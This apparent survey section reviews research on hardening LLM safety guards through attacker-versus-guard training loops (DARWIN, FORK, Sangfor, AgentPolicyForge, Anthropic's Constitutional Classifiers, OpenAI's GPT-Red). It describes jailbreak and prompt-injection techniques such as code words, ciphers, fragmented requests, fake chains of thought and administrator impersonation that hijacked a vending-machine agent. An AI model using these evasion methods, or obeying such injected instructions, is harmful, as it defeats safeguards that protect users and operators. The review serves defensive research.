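BAGEL responds to a new attack by adding a classifier. Many other systems instead retrain a single guard each round on attacks that got past its latest version. This own-miss training does not use other layers' misses, but it produces a series of saved guards and often saved attackers. Researchers can test these against one another to see what each round fixed, what it broke, and whether new attackers still got through.

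### DARWIN's training loop

*DARWIN* alternates between an attacker and a guard. The attacker rewrites prompts using a library of strategies that grows from 50 to 200, and it learns from the guard's verdicts which strategy to try after another fails. The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's guard.

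A round has four steps.

1. The attacker rewrites harmful prompts so that the guard calls them safe, and harmless prompts so that the guard calls them unsafe.
2. It stops at the first rewrite that fools the guard. If 20 attempts fail, it keeps the last one.
3. Another language model discards rewrites that changed the original request or its correct label.
4. The guard trains on the remaining rewrites together with the original prompts.

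The third step is there because training on rewrites that had lost their harmful purpose would make the guard flag harmless text. *WARD* uses a validator for a similar reason.

For a prompt $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a disguised version $\tilde{x}$, the guard $G$ minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(G(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(G(x), y\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gives to the correct label. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, so disguised and original prompts count equally. The original prompts are there to keep the guard from getting worse at ordinary requests.

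This loss gives more weight to examples the guard gets wrong, without any explicit reweighting. The loss is about 2.3 if the guard gives the correct label a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if it gives it 90%. The failed disguises from the second step therefore stay in the training data but have much less influence than the successful ones.

Attacks make up little of the training data. Each round's 500 examples consist of 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the 250 original prompts. Over 20 rounds, the guard trains on about 500 disguised attacks.

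The many harmless training examples help keep the guard from blocking harmless prompts. When *DARWIN* left these examples undisguised, the guard caught more harmful prompts but also blocked far more harmless ones. The share of harmless prompts it let through fell from 98.8% to 81.5% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and from 80.0% to 59.0% on a set designed to test for false refusals. Without any harmless examples, these shares fell to 58.2% and 25.0%. A guard trained only on attacks apparently learns to treat an unusual format as a sign of harm.

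### Training on the current guard's gaps

*DARWIN* compares the full loop with four variants given the same budget and number of training samples. The figures are average recall over nine public test collections.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| One fixed data set, written by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
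| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker that gets no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

A guard soon recognises most of the attacks in a fixed data set, so the data becomes less useful for training. Writing new attacks each round with the same 200 strategies raised recall by 2.9 points. Letting the strategy library grow without feedback from the guard did slightly worse than starting with all 200 strategies, and adding the feedback raised recall by another 3.3 points. Aiming the attacks at the current guard's gaps probably helped most, more than growing the library did. The results appear to come from single training runs, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much.

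All nine collections are also fixed, and a guard that does well on fixed prompts can still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts. The untrained Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, when they were entered as written. The attacker with 200 strategies and up to 60 tries per request got 99.7% of them past the same guard, after an average of 2.7 tries.

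### Attackers against guards from other rounds

Researchers can look for displacement by saving the attacker and the guard at each stage and testing every pair. In the made-up example below, attacker n developed its attacks against guard n−1, and guard n then trained on those attacks. The figures are attack success rates.

| | Guard 0 | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
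| Attacker 2 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Every repair in this example works, and no guard loses its earlier defenses, but the result is pure displacement because each new attacker still succeeds 60% of the time against the guard it trained against. The average over all three attackers falls from 60% to 43% to 27% only because each successive guard has trained on attacks from more of them. A loop's progress against attackers who adapt has to be measured by how often each attacker beats the guard it trained against.

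*DARWIN* saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and tested all 49 pairs on HarmBench, again with up to 60 tries per request. Later attackers did better against earlier guards, and later guards held up better against earlier attackers. Both results would also appear in a case like the earlier made-up example. The 84% success rate mentioned earlier comes from pairing a later attacker, with 150 strategies, against an earlier guard, with 50. *DARWIN* concludes that newly developed attacks kept exposing weaknesses as the guards improved.

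*FORK* gives more detail on how each new attacker fared. Its guard is a language model that checks an AI agent's actions, such as sending a payment. The guard develops through changes to a list of written instructions on what to approve and how to word a rejection, while its weights stay fixed. The attacker has its own list, reads every rejection, and gets five tries at each harmful goal.

The attackers and the guard each went through four updates. *FORK* then tested every attacker against every guard on the 65 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks from training. Without a guard, the attackers succeeded about 97% of the time on average. That average fell to 51.0% with the initial guard, 36.5% after one guard update, and 32.7% after two. The last two guard updates brought no further improvement.

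The newest attackers did a little better than these averages:

| Guard | Success of the previous attacker | Success of the newly updated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| After one update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After two updates | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After three updates | 37.5% | 39.1% |

In the last column, success rates stay between 36% and 39%, with no downward trend. The average over all attackers fell between the first two of these guards, but a newly updated attacker did about as well against the second as against the first. With 65 pairs, each pair is about 1.5 percentage points, so the three attacker updates added roughly one, three and one successes. That is too few to show that the attackers were improving faster than the guards. All these figures come from training tasks.

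On a separate test with new tasks and an adaptive attacker, the trained guard lowered attack success to 31.1%, from 39.3% with the starting guard. But the starting guard explained its rejections, and the attacker could use those explanations. An untrained guard that always gave the same uninformative message allowed 30.3%, so the training mostly reversed the increase in attack success caused by the explanations. The training's main benefit was in usefulness, since agents under attack completed 68.4% of their legitimate tasks with the trained guard and 58.6% with the uninformative one.

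### Forgetting in later rounds

The same kind of table can also show forgetting, when a guard is worse at stopping an attacker than an earlier guard was. In *FORK*, the second update of the attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guard with two updates. It was the strongest attacker against the guard with three updates, so its success rate there must have been at least 39.1%. Some of the increase may be chance, but it is a good reason to keep old checkpoints. *FORK* deployed the guard with two updates, which had the lowest attack success rate both on average and against its strongest attacker.

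Old attackers can also be useful as training opponents. Let $M_{ij}$ be the success rate of attacker $i$ against guard $j$. *FORK* treats this table as a zero-sum game, much as Freund and Schapire did with their table of mistakes, and looks for the mix of attackers $x$ that does best against the best possible mix of guards $y$:

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top M y.$$

The guard then trains against attackers drawn mostly from this mix, with a small chance of drawing any other attacker. When *FORK* used only the latest opponent each time, attack success on the new tasks was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% using the mix. Each figure comes from a single training run.

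*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard that the security company Sangfor runs in production and retrains whenever its security team confirms a new kind of threat. Language models write about 4,000 training examples for the threat, half of them harmful. Sangfor goes further to prevent forgetting by training a new guard from the base model each time, using the examples it has kept for every threat so far. If a round goes wrong, the company can discard the new guard.

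Because this training set keeps growing, Ming and colleagues keep only part of each batch. The deployed guard judges every example eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example is hard if the guard gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower, and easy otherwise. All the hard examples stay. If there are $H_y$ hard examples with label $y$, then up to

$$\rho_y H_y$$

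easy ones with that label stay as well. The rate $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other.

In the round on role-play prompts, the original guard was much too strict and blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The published totals imply that about 1,100 of the hard examples were harmless and 570 were harmful. The rule adds about 275 easy harmless examples and 285 easy harmful ones, which lowers the ratio of harmless to harmful examples from 1.9 to 1.6. Swapping the rule's rates for harmless and harmful examples would have raised the ratio to 2.3.

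Ming and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the examples on two threats:

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 0.973 | 4,000 | 0.985 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 0.901 | 1,674 | 0.894 |
| Hard and easy, rates swapped | 2,980 | 0.940 | 2,368 | 0.973 |
| Hard and easy, by the rule | 2,740 | 0.986 | 2,235 | 0.984 |

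Training only on what the guard got wrong or was unsure about lowered F1 by 0.07 to 0.09 compared with training on the whole batch. On gambling, the guard trained this way missed 10% of the harmful prompts and blocked nearly 9% of the harmless ones. In cross-miss training, a layer trained only on another layer's misses might also do badly, even on closely related prompts, unless its training data included some easy ones. Training with the rule itself worked about as well as training on the whole batch while using 56% to 69% of the examples, so the rule's main benefit is a smaller training set.

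### A deployment test and its record

Each retrained guard has to pass a test before it replaces the old one. If its F1 on the new threat is below 0.90, the system generates new training data. If that score is at least 0.95 and the guard's F1 has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any earlier threat, the new guard goes into production. Otherwise, the guard gets an additional stage of reinforcement learning that penalises its remaining errors, and is tested again. After a second failure, people take over.

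The comparison is always with the previous version, so a guard could in principle lose 0.05 on an old threat in every round and still pass. That didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The table gives F1 on test sets built mainly from real customer traffic, with the threats in the order in which the company trained on them:

| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous misinformation | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
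|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Once the guard had trained on a threat, its score on that threat never dropped by more than 0.01 from one version to the next. This is good evidence that retraining on everything prevents forgetting, at least over six rounds. Ming and colleagues don't compare this guard with one that keeps its old weights and trains only on the new threat, so the results don't show how much forgetting the full retraining prevented.

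The guard's scores on threats it had not yet trained on are less encouraging. Training on five other threats raised the score for mathematical notation only from 0.58 to 0.69, and a single round on the threat itself then raised it to 0.97. The score for false territorial claims barely moved until the guard trained on them. These threats differ a lot, so much transfer from gambling to mathematical notation would be surprising, but an attacker can also choose an attack that differs just as much from those the guard has trained on.

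Extra training on known threats may make a guard worse on unknown ones. In the fifth round, the reinforcement learning stage improved the scores for all five threats that the guard had trained on, for example from 0.935 to 0.984 for role-play. But the score for mathematical notation, which the guard had not yet trained on, fell from 0.732 to 0.687. This is only one case, but the deployment test would not have caught the drop, because it checks only the new threat and the earlier ones.

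The threats in this table came from real use rather than an attacker model, which makes them more realistic in one respect. But it also means that nobody knows whether users turned to a new kind of prompt because the company had blocked the old one. Such displacement was possible because gaps remained open until someone trained the system on them. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, most of them probably within a day or so, since a round took 16 to 24 hours. It failed twice on the remaining threat, attacks in a language with little training data, which then went to the security team.

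Having a person decide when to start each round also avoids a problem with AdaptiveGuard, the guard that updates itself when prompts look unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues ran it on the same threats, it never updated on either kind of misinformation because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

### New strategies or more data

A guard trained for ten rounds gets more data than one trained for a single round, so it might improve even if the attacker never learned anything new. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a control to separate the effect of more data from the effect of an attacker that keeps learning. Its guard checks whether an AI agent's actions comply with written policies, such as a $500 limit on transfers. An attack succeeds if the agent breaks a policy before the guard blocks anything.

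In each of ten rounds, a language model uses an archive of attack strategies to write new requests. The guard then trains on the actions the agent takes in response, including violations the guard missed and permitted actions it blocked. In one run, the archive grew from 18 to 25 strategies. A control run began with the same guard and the same budget for generating new requests, but its archive stayed at 18, so its guard got new data in every round without any new strategies.

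*DARWIN* and *FORK* include similar controls:

| | Before training | Fixed strategies | Updated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DARWIN*: harmful prompts missed | 15.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| *FORK*: attack success | 39.3% | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Shang and colleagues: attack success | 19.6% | 10.8% | 8.2% |

Guards trained against fixed attack strategies achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement in *DARWIN* and in the work by Shang and colleagues, and a little over 40% in *FORK*. The *DARWIN* comparison favors the control because its fixed attacker started with the 200 strategies that the evolving attacker had accumulated. When the attacker was fixed at 100 strategies, the share was about 54%.

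The remaining advantage in the work by Shang and colleagues is also narrower than it looks. Their guard can respond to an action at five levels, and in the main test only the highest blocks it. The guard trained with the growing archive stopped 15 attacks that the control guard let through. In 13 of these cases, the control guard had flagged the action for verification but not blocked it. When Shang and colleagues counted such flags as blocks, the control guard missed one fewer attack than the guard trained with the archive. Training on the new strategies mostly led the guard to block violations that it would otherwise only have flagged. It also raised the share of legitimate tasks the guard disrupted from 6.7% to 7.5%.

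On tasks from unfamiliar groups of environments, the growing archive lowered attack success from 9.2% to 7.9%, but the 95% interval for this difference includes zero. The comparison uses only one run of each kind.

New strategies seem to matter more when the test attacks are unfamiliar. *DARWIN* kept several attack families out of training, choosing them by how they work rather than by their wording. It then tested every guard on 100 harmful requests rewritten with 30 strategies from these families. The full loop cut attack success from 54% to 26%. The guard that kept training against the original 50 strategies ended at 49%, and the one whose attacker grew without feedback ended at 38%. More data from the same few strategies hardly helped against new families, but a wider range of strategies did.

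The 26% is for prompts written in advance, without any feedback from the guard. If a user could try ten such strategies and each worked independently 26% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.74^{10} \approx 0.95.$$

Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the real figure may well be lower. But an attacker who can learn from failed attempts would do better than one who picks strategies blindly.

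### Attackers from outside the loop

A table of results by round includes only the attackers built for it. If the last attacker does badly against the last guard, the guard may be robust, or the attacker's search method may have stopped finding new attacks. *FORK* acknowledges this limit. An attacker optimised at length against the finished guard might find other failures.

An earlier test involved KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Researchers had found that it could lose to weak programs that exploited how it judged circular groups of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to fix this by repeatedly training new adversaries and retraining the Go program against them. They also tried training on hand-made positions and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks,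 but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same circular pattern, so training on many examples of one kind of attack had not stopped that kind of attack. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed and it is always clear who has won.

*DARWIN* reports a similar result for language models. Two other methods, LSA and MAGIC, also train an attacker and a defender in alternation, but their defender is the chatbot itself, not a separate guard. The attacker from *DARWIN* succeeded on 92% to 100% of harmful requests against the models these two projects released, with an average of 3 to 21 tries. Training had made these models more resistant to their own attackers, but evidently gave them little protection against a different one.

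A table of rounds can therefore prove that gaps remain, but not that they are gone. It is most informative about displacement when it includes an attacker developed against the final guard by a different method, with a stated number of tries. None of the final guards in *DARWIN*, *FORK* or the work by Shang and colleagues is known to have passed such a test.

### The other layers in the stack

These loops provide much less evidence about decorrelation. *DARWIN* selects rewritten prompts for the guard's training data without checking whether a chatbot would answer them. A second layer has a weak influence, because a new strategy joins the attacker's library only if it works at least 80% of the time against a small safety-trained model. The guard therefore learns about strategies that can defeat a model's safety training, but not specifically about the prompts that do.

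The published attack results don't fill this gap. On HarmBench, the attacker succeeded on 99.7% of requests against Qwen3Guard and on 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, in separate tests. It must therefore have beaten both on at least 77.9% of the requests. But it could use a different prompt against each, as Alotaibi and Ahmed warn. The share of requests on which the same prompt would have beaten both could be anywhere from 0 to 78.2%.

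*FORK* comes closer, because it counts an attack as successful only if the agent attempts the harmful action and the guard approves it. The guard trained alongside one agent, Qwen3-Next, and *FORK* then tested it with two others:

| Agent | Attack success without the guard | With the guard | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (used in training) | 95.0% | 31.1% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9% | 21.0% | 28% |
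| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 19.5% | 29% |

The largest share remains for Qwen3-Next, the guard's training partner, where one would expect the smallest if the guard had specialised in its partner's weaknesses. The share is not quite a conditional miss rate, because the attacker adapts to the guard and may use different attacks when it is present. Still, there is no sign here that training the guard together with an agent made it especially good at catching the attacks that get past that agent.

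## Red teaming of whole systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried parts of the method on models they offer to the public. Anthropic paid people to attack its guarded models and responded to what they found mainly by letting its guards read more of the conversation. OpenAI trained an attacker model at great expense, then trained its main model on the attacker's output. Anthropic attacked its model and guards together after each major change, whereas OpenAI mostly tested its model alone.

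### How Anthropic trained its first guards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of guards around Anthropic's Claude models. These were an input guard and an output guard, which judged the reply without seeing the prompt.

Both guards are language models trained largely on synthetic examples. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote requests and replies on these topics. Anthropic automatically translated and paraphrased these texts, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to invent new ones. Unlike the loop in *DARWIN*, this process did not select attacks by whether the current guard missed them.

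The training did divide the work between the layers in one respect, because the input guard also learned to block prompts that set up a code with the model or disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. An output guard that never sees the prompt can't be expected to catch such replies. This is close to cross-miss training, except that the developers anticipated the output guard's misses instead of collecting them.

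Sharma and colleagues had also tried training a model on successful red-team attacks to remove its harmful behaviour. In these preliminary experiments, the training did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate guards.

They later ran a random tenth of their red teamers' prompts against several versions of the system:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
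|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | |
| Safety training | about 14% | 88% |
| Safety training and input guard | 2% | 14% |
| Safety training and both guards | 0.5% | 25% |

The last column gives rough conditional miss rates. Safety training stopped few of the attacks that worked on an unprotected model, while the output guard stopped about three-quarters of those that got past the other two layers. The published results don't include the output guard's miss rate by itself, so $\varphi$ can't be calculated. The success rate without any safeguards is probably low because red teamers had reworded prompts until they no longer asked for anything harmful.

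### Two rounds of attacks on the first generation

In the first large test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained such answers to more than six.

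However, this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about a stack people would want to use. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by making a question sound harmless or by producing very long replies that contained many of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the output guard had flagged the reply, and retraining would not have fixed that bug.

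Anthropic then built a more usable version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that the guards cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that beat the model. Anthropic chose the thresholds to catch as many of these same attacks as possible within limits on false refusals, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

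The test set included 5,681 attacks that used tricks absent from the guards' training. The output guard did better on these than on attacks that used familiar tricks. Sharma and colleagues point out that a prompt new to the input guard can still produce a reply that is familiar to the output guard. They also suspect that the unfamiliar attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. If so, a layer that reads different text from the other layers can help against new attacks without having been trained on them.

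In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case. Anthropic kept the guards the same throughout, so attackers could keep refining an attack that had partly worked. An automatic grader also gave them faster feedback than a real criminal would get.

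The 4.4% on fixed attacks was little help in estimating the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. Successful strategies in the challenge included ciphers, role-play and code words, such as "water" for the name of a nerve agent. The input guard had been trained to catch code words like this, but evidently missed some.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks in the earlier test, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the focus by arguing that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps. In their simple model, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 with an unguarded assistant. With a guarded one, an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail otherwise, which gives an average probability of

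$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

They estimate that the guards reduce the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude for a process with 50 independent steps. Under the same assumptions, the chance for a process with only five steps falls to $(0.77/0.95)^5 \approx 0.35$ of its original value. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for short tasks and for attackers who already know most of the steps.

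### Retraining a guard and changing what it reads

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues identified the two kinds of attack described at the start, fragmented requests and coded replies. Both work because each guard checks only half of the exchange.

Retraining can't fully fix an output guard's weakness to coded replies. Suppose 1,000 replies contain the same text about food flavourings. In 990 conversations the user is asking about cooking, and in the other 10 the flavourings are code words for chemicals. A guard that reads only replies has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either misses the 10 attacks or blocks 990 harmless replies. More training data can change which error it makes, but can't prevent both. A guard that also reads the prompt may be able to tell the two groups apart. Real coded replies usually differ a little from ordinary ones, so retraining an output guard may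 help somewhat, but attackers can try to reduce the difference.

The exchange guard first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches together with the prompt. It can catch fragmented requests because the model often reassembles the fragments in its reply, in a form that looks like the ciphers the guard was trained to block.

Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange guard by giving their standard input guard the replies as well as the inputs, without developing any special training for it. It replaced two older guards that each had access to only half of the exchange. This left the stack with one layer fewer, and the single guard did better in red teaming than the two it replaced.

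### Results of the second generation

Cunningham and colleagues then built two versions that use less compute. The first runs a small exchange guard on every exchange and a larger one only on those the small guard flags. The second, the production version, replaces the small guard with a probe, and it judges flagged exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score and the larger guard's score.

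They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack strategy got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Version | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
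| One exchange guard | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange guards in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange guard | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and they took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But separate guards refused only 0.073% in the later comparison, so most of the drop came from improvements other than the new design.

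The small counts also weaken the evidence for greater robustness. If separate guards and the exchange guard were equally vulnerable per query, the 15 vulnerabilities found in the two would still split at least this favourably for the exchange guard about a quarter of the time. The same calculation comparing the production version with separate guards gives about 15%.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is no stronger as evidence of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that four attacks on the separate guards got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce only about 1.1 such attacks on average. A system no better than the old one would therefore have had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the test.

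Experts outside the bounty programme did better against the version with two exchange guards and found universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. British and US government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't give their results separately.

### What caused the improvement

Replacing separate guards with an exchange guard comes closest to showing the effect of changing what a layer reads. The change involved no new training method, and the vulnerability rate fell by about half. But the exchange guard was also a larger model than the old output guard, and it protected Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the change in protected model to matter much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the guards. They didn't test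 a larger output guard that still read only replies, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of context.

The later steps changed even more at once. The guards were fine-tuned from newer models, half of the target questions were new, the bounty paid more for universal attacks, and red teamers got sample questions along with the grading criteria. Some of these changes made the attackers' work easier, and some may have made it harder.

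A comparison on a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges gives better evidence that it helps to have layers read different things. A probe combined with an external guard let through fewer attacks than two external guards combined. The probe had trained on only part of the same data, so its advantage can't come from having trained on more attacks. Its scores were also less correlated with those of the external guard. However, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test exchanges. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the guard.

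It is unclear how much the guards gained from training on successful attacks and how much from the new design. For this comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red teamers whose work had never gone into training, which implies that other red teamers' exchanges had. But they don't report how much of this material the guards trained on, and they don't compare guards trained with and without it. They list automated red teaming as a way to improve the training data in future.

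### An attacker trained against many models

OpenAI put much more emphasis on generating successful attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attacks that worked. It specialises in both indirect prompt injections, which are planted in what an AI agent reads, and direct ones, which are chat messages that try to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI had earlier trained a similar attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser.

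A round of GPT-Red's training works as follows.

1. The system picks a task, a defender model and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. It tries drafts on the defender, observes the response and revises them.
3. Automatic checks give no reward for invalid attacks, for instance those that change something an outsider couldn't control.
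4. GPT-Red gets a reward if its final attack succeeds. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

The variety of defenders was important because, in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. Attacks tailored to each model are more useful than one trick that works everywhere to a developer who wants training data that covers many gaps.

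A smaller experiment shows displacement as it happens. The attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker began with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Its later attacks included fake chains of thought, which imitate the notes a model writes while reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

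The defender nevertheless kept improving on tests outside its training. It also became more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn, even when those attackers could try out and refine their attacks. So in this experiment, the attackers' shifts to new strategies did not cancel out the benefit of training, and they gave the defender new attacks to learn from.

### GPT-5.6 before and after

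OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's predecessors had already contributed to earlier models. Wallace and colleagues write that this began with GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) says it began with GPT-5.3.

The largest reported change is in resistance to fake chains of thought. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had been trained to prioritise developers' instructions, but not on these attacks. The two models differ in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. Still, such a large jump on one specific weakness is hard to attribute to general progress alone.

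OpenAI also tested whether the training carried over to harder attacks. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested the model on the stronger half. It also held out one data set from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. Errors in the labels keep the highest possible rate somewhat below 100%, but many attacks still succeeded in the tests with weaker results.

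GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded much less often than its attacks on earlier models. On average, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded in indirect-injection scenarios different from those in its training. OpenAI reports a success rate of 0.05% for direct injections. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks by querying the model and revising its drafts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 17 for an even chance of getting through at a 4% success rate, and nearly 1,400 at 0.05%.

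However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender was the last to train. In *FORK*, an attacker that got another round of training did about as well against the improved guard as its predecessor had against the previous one. To find out whether the same would happen here, OpenAI would have to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and then measure its success again. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers, which would provide such a test.

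OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not become more inclined to refuse legitimate requests.

### Comparisons with human attackers

The indirect-injection scenarios come from a public competition in late 2025 in which people tried to hijack AI agents. In OpenAI's replica of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The later figure of under 4% isn't directly comparable because it is an average over attempts.

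Part of GPT-Red's lead came from its tools. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had a single attempt and considerably better when it could test its drafts on the defender, though GPT-Red still outperformed it. The researchers caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

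GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, except one that the grader had wrongly scored as a success. Because GPT-Red had not produced these attacks, they are a useful check on overfitting. But the participants had written them against older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show how skilled people would fare against the new model.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked a complete system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published its post. This is end-to-end red teaming, but the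 published account covers only the first half of the cycle because it includes no attack on the repaired system.

### What the two programmes test

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that an attacker had learned by breaking earlier models. This is own-miss training across several generations of one layer. OpenAI did not select attacks by whether its other safeguards had missed them. Wallace and colleagues also ran the repeated attack on each model without system-level protections, which they note makes attacks succeed more often than they would in practice. The results therefore also don't show whether the model's remaining misses overlap with those of the other layers.

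Anthropic's programme provides more evidence about stacks, because its red teamers attacked the model and guards together and the second generation responded to attacks that had got past the whole stack. But that response mainly changed how information was divided between layers, and the published results don't show what retraining on those attacks would have achieved by itself. Anthropic's tests also concern people who misuse a chatbot, while GPT-Red mostly concerns outsiders who hijack someone else's agent. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for forbidden content, so its success with injections may not carry over to them.

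Both companies chose their own test questions, graders and attackers' budgets. This matters less when they report failures, because neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate them. The universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's guards and the hijacked vending machine prove that gaps existed. A low rate of successful attacks is harder to interpret because it depends on the attackers' skill and the grader. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

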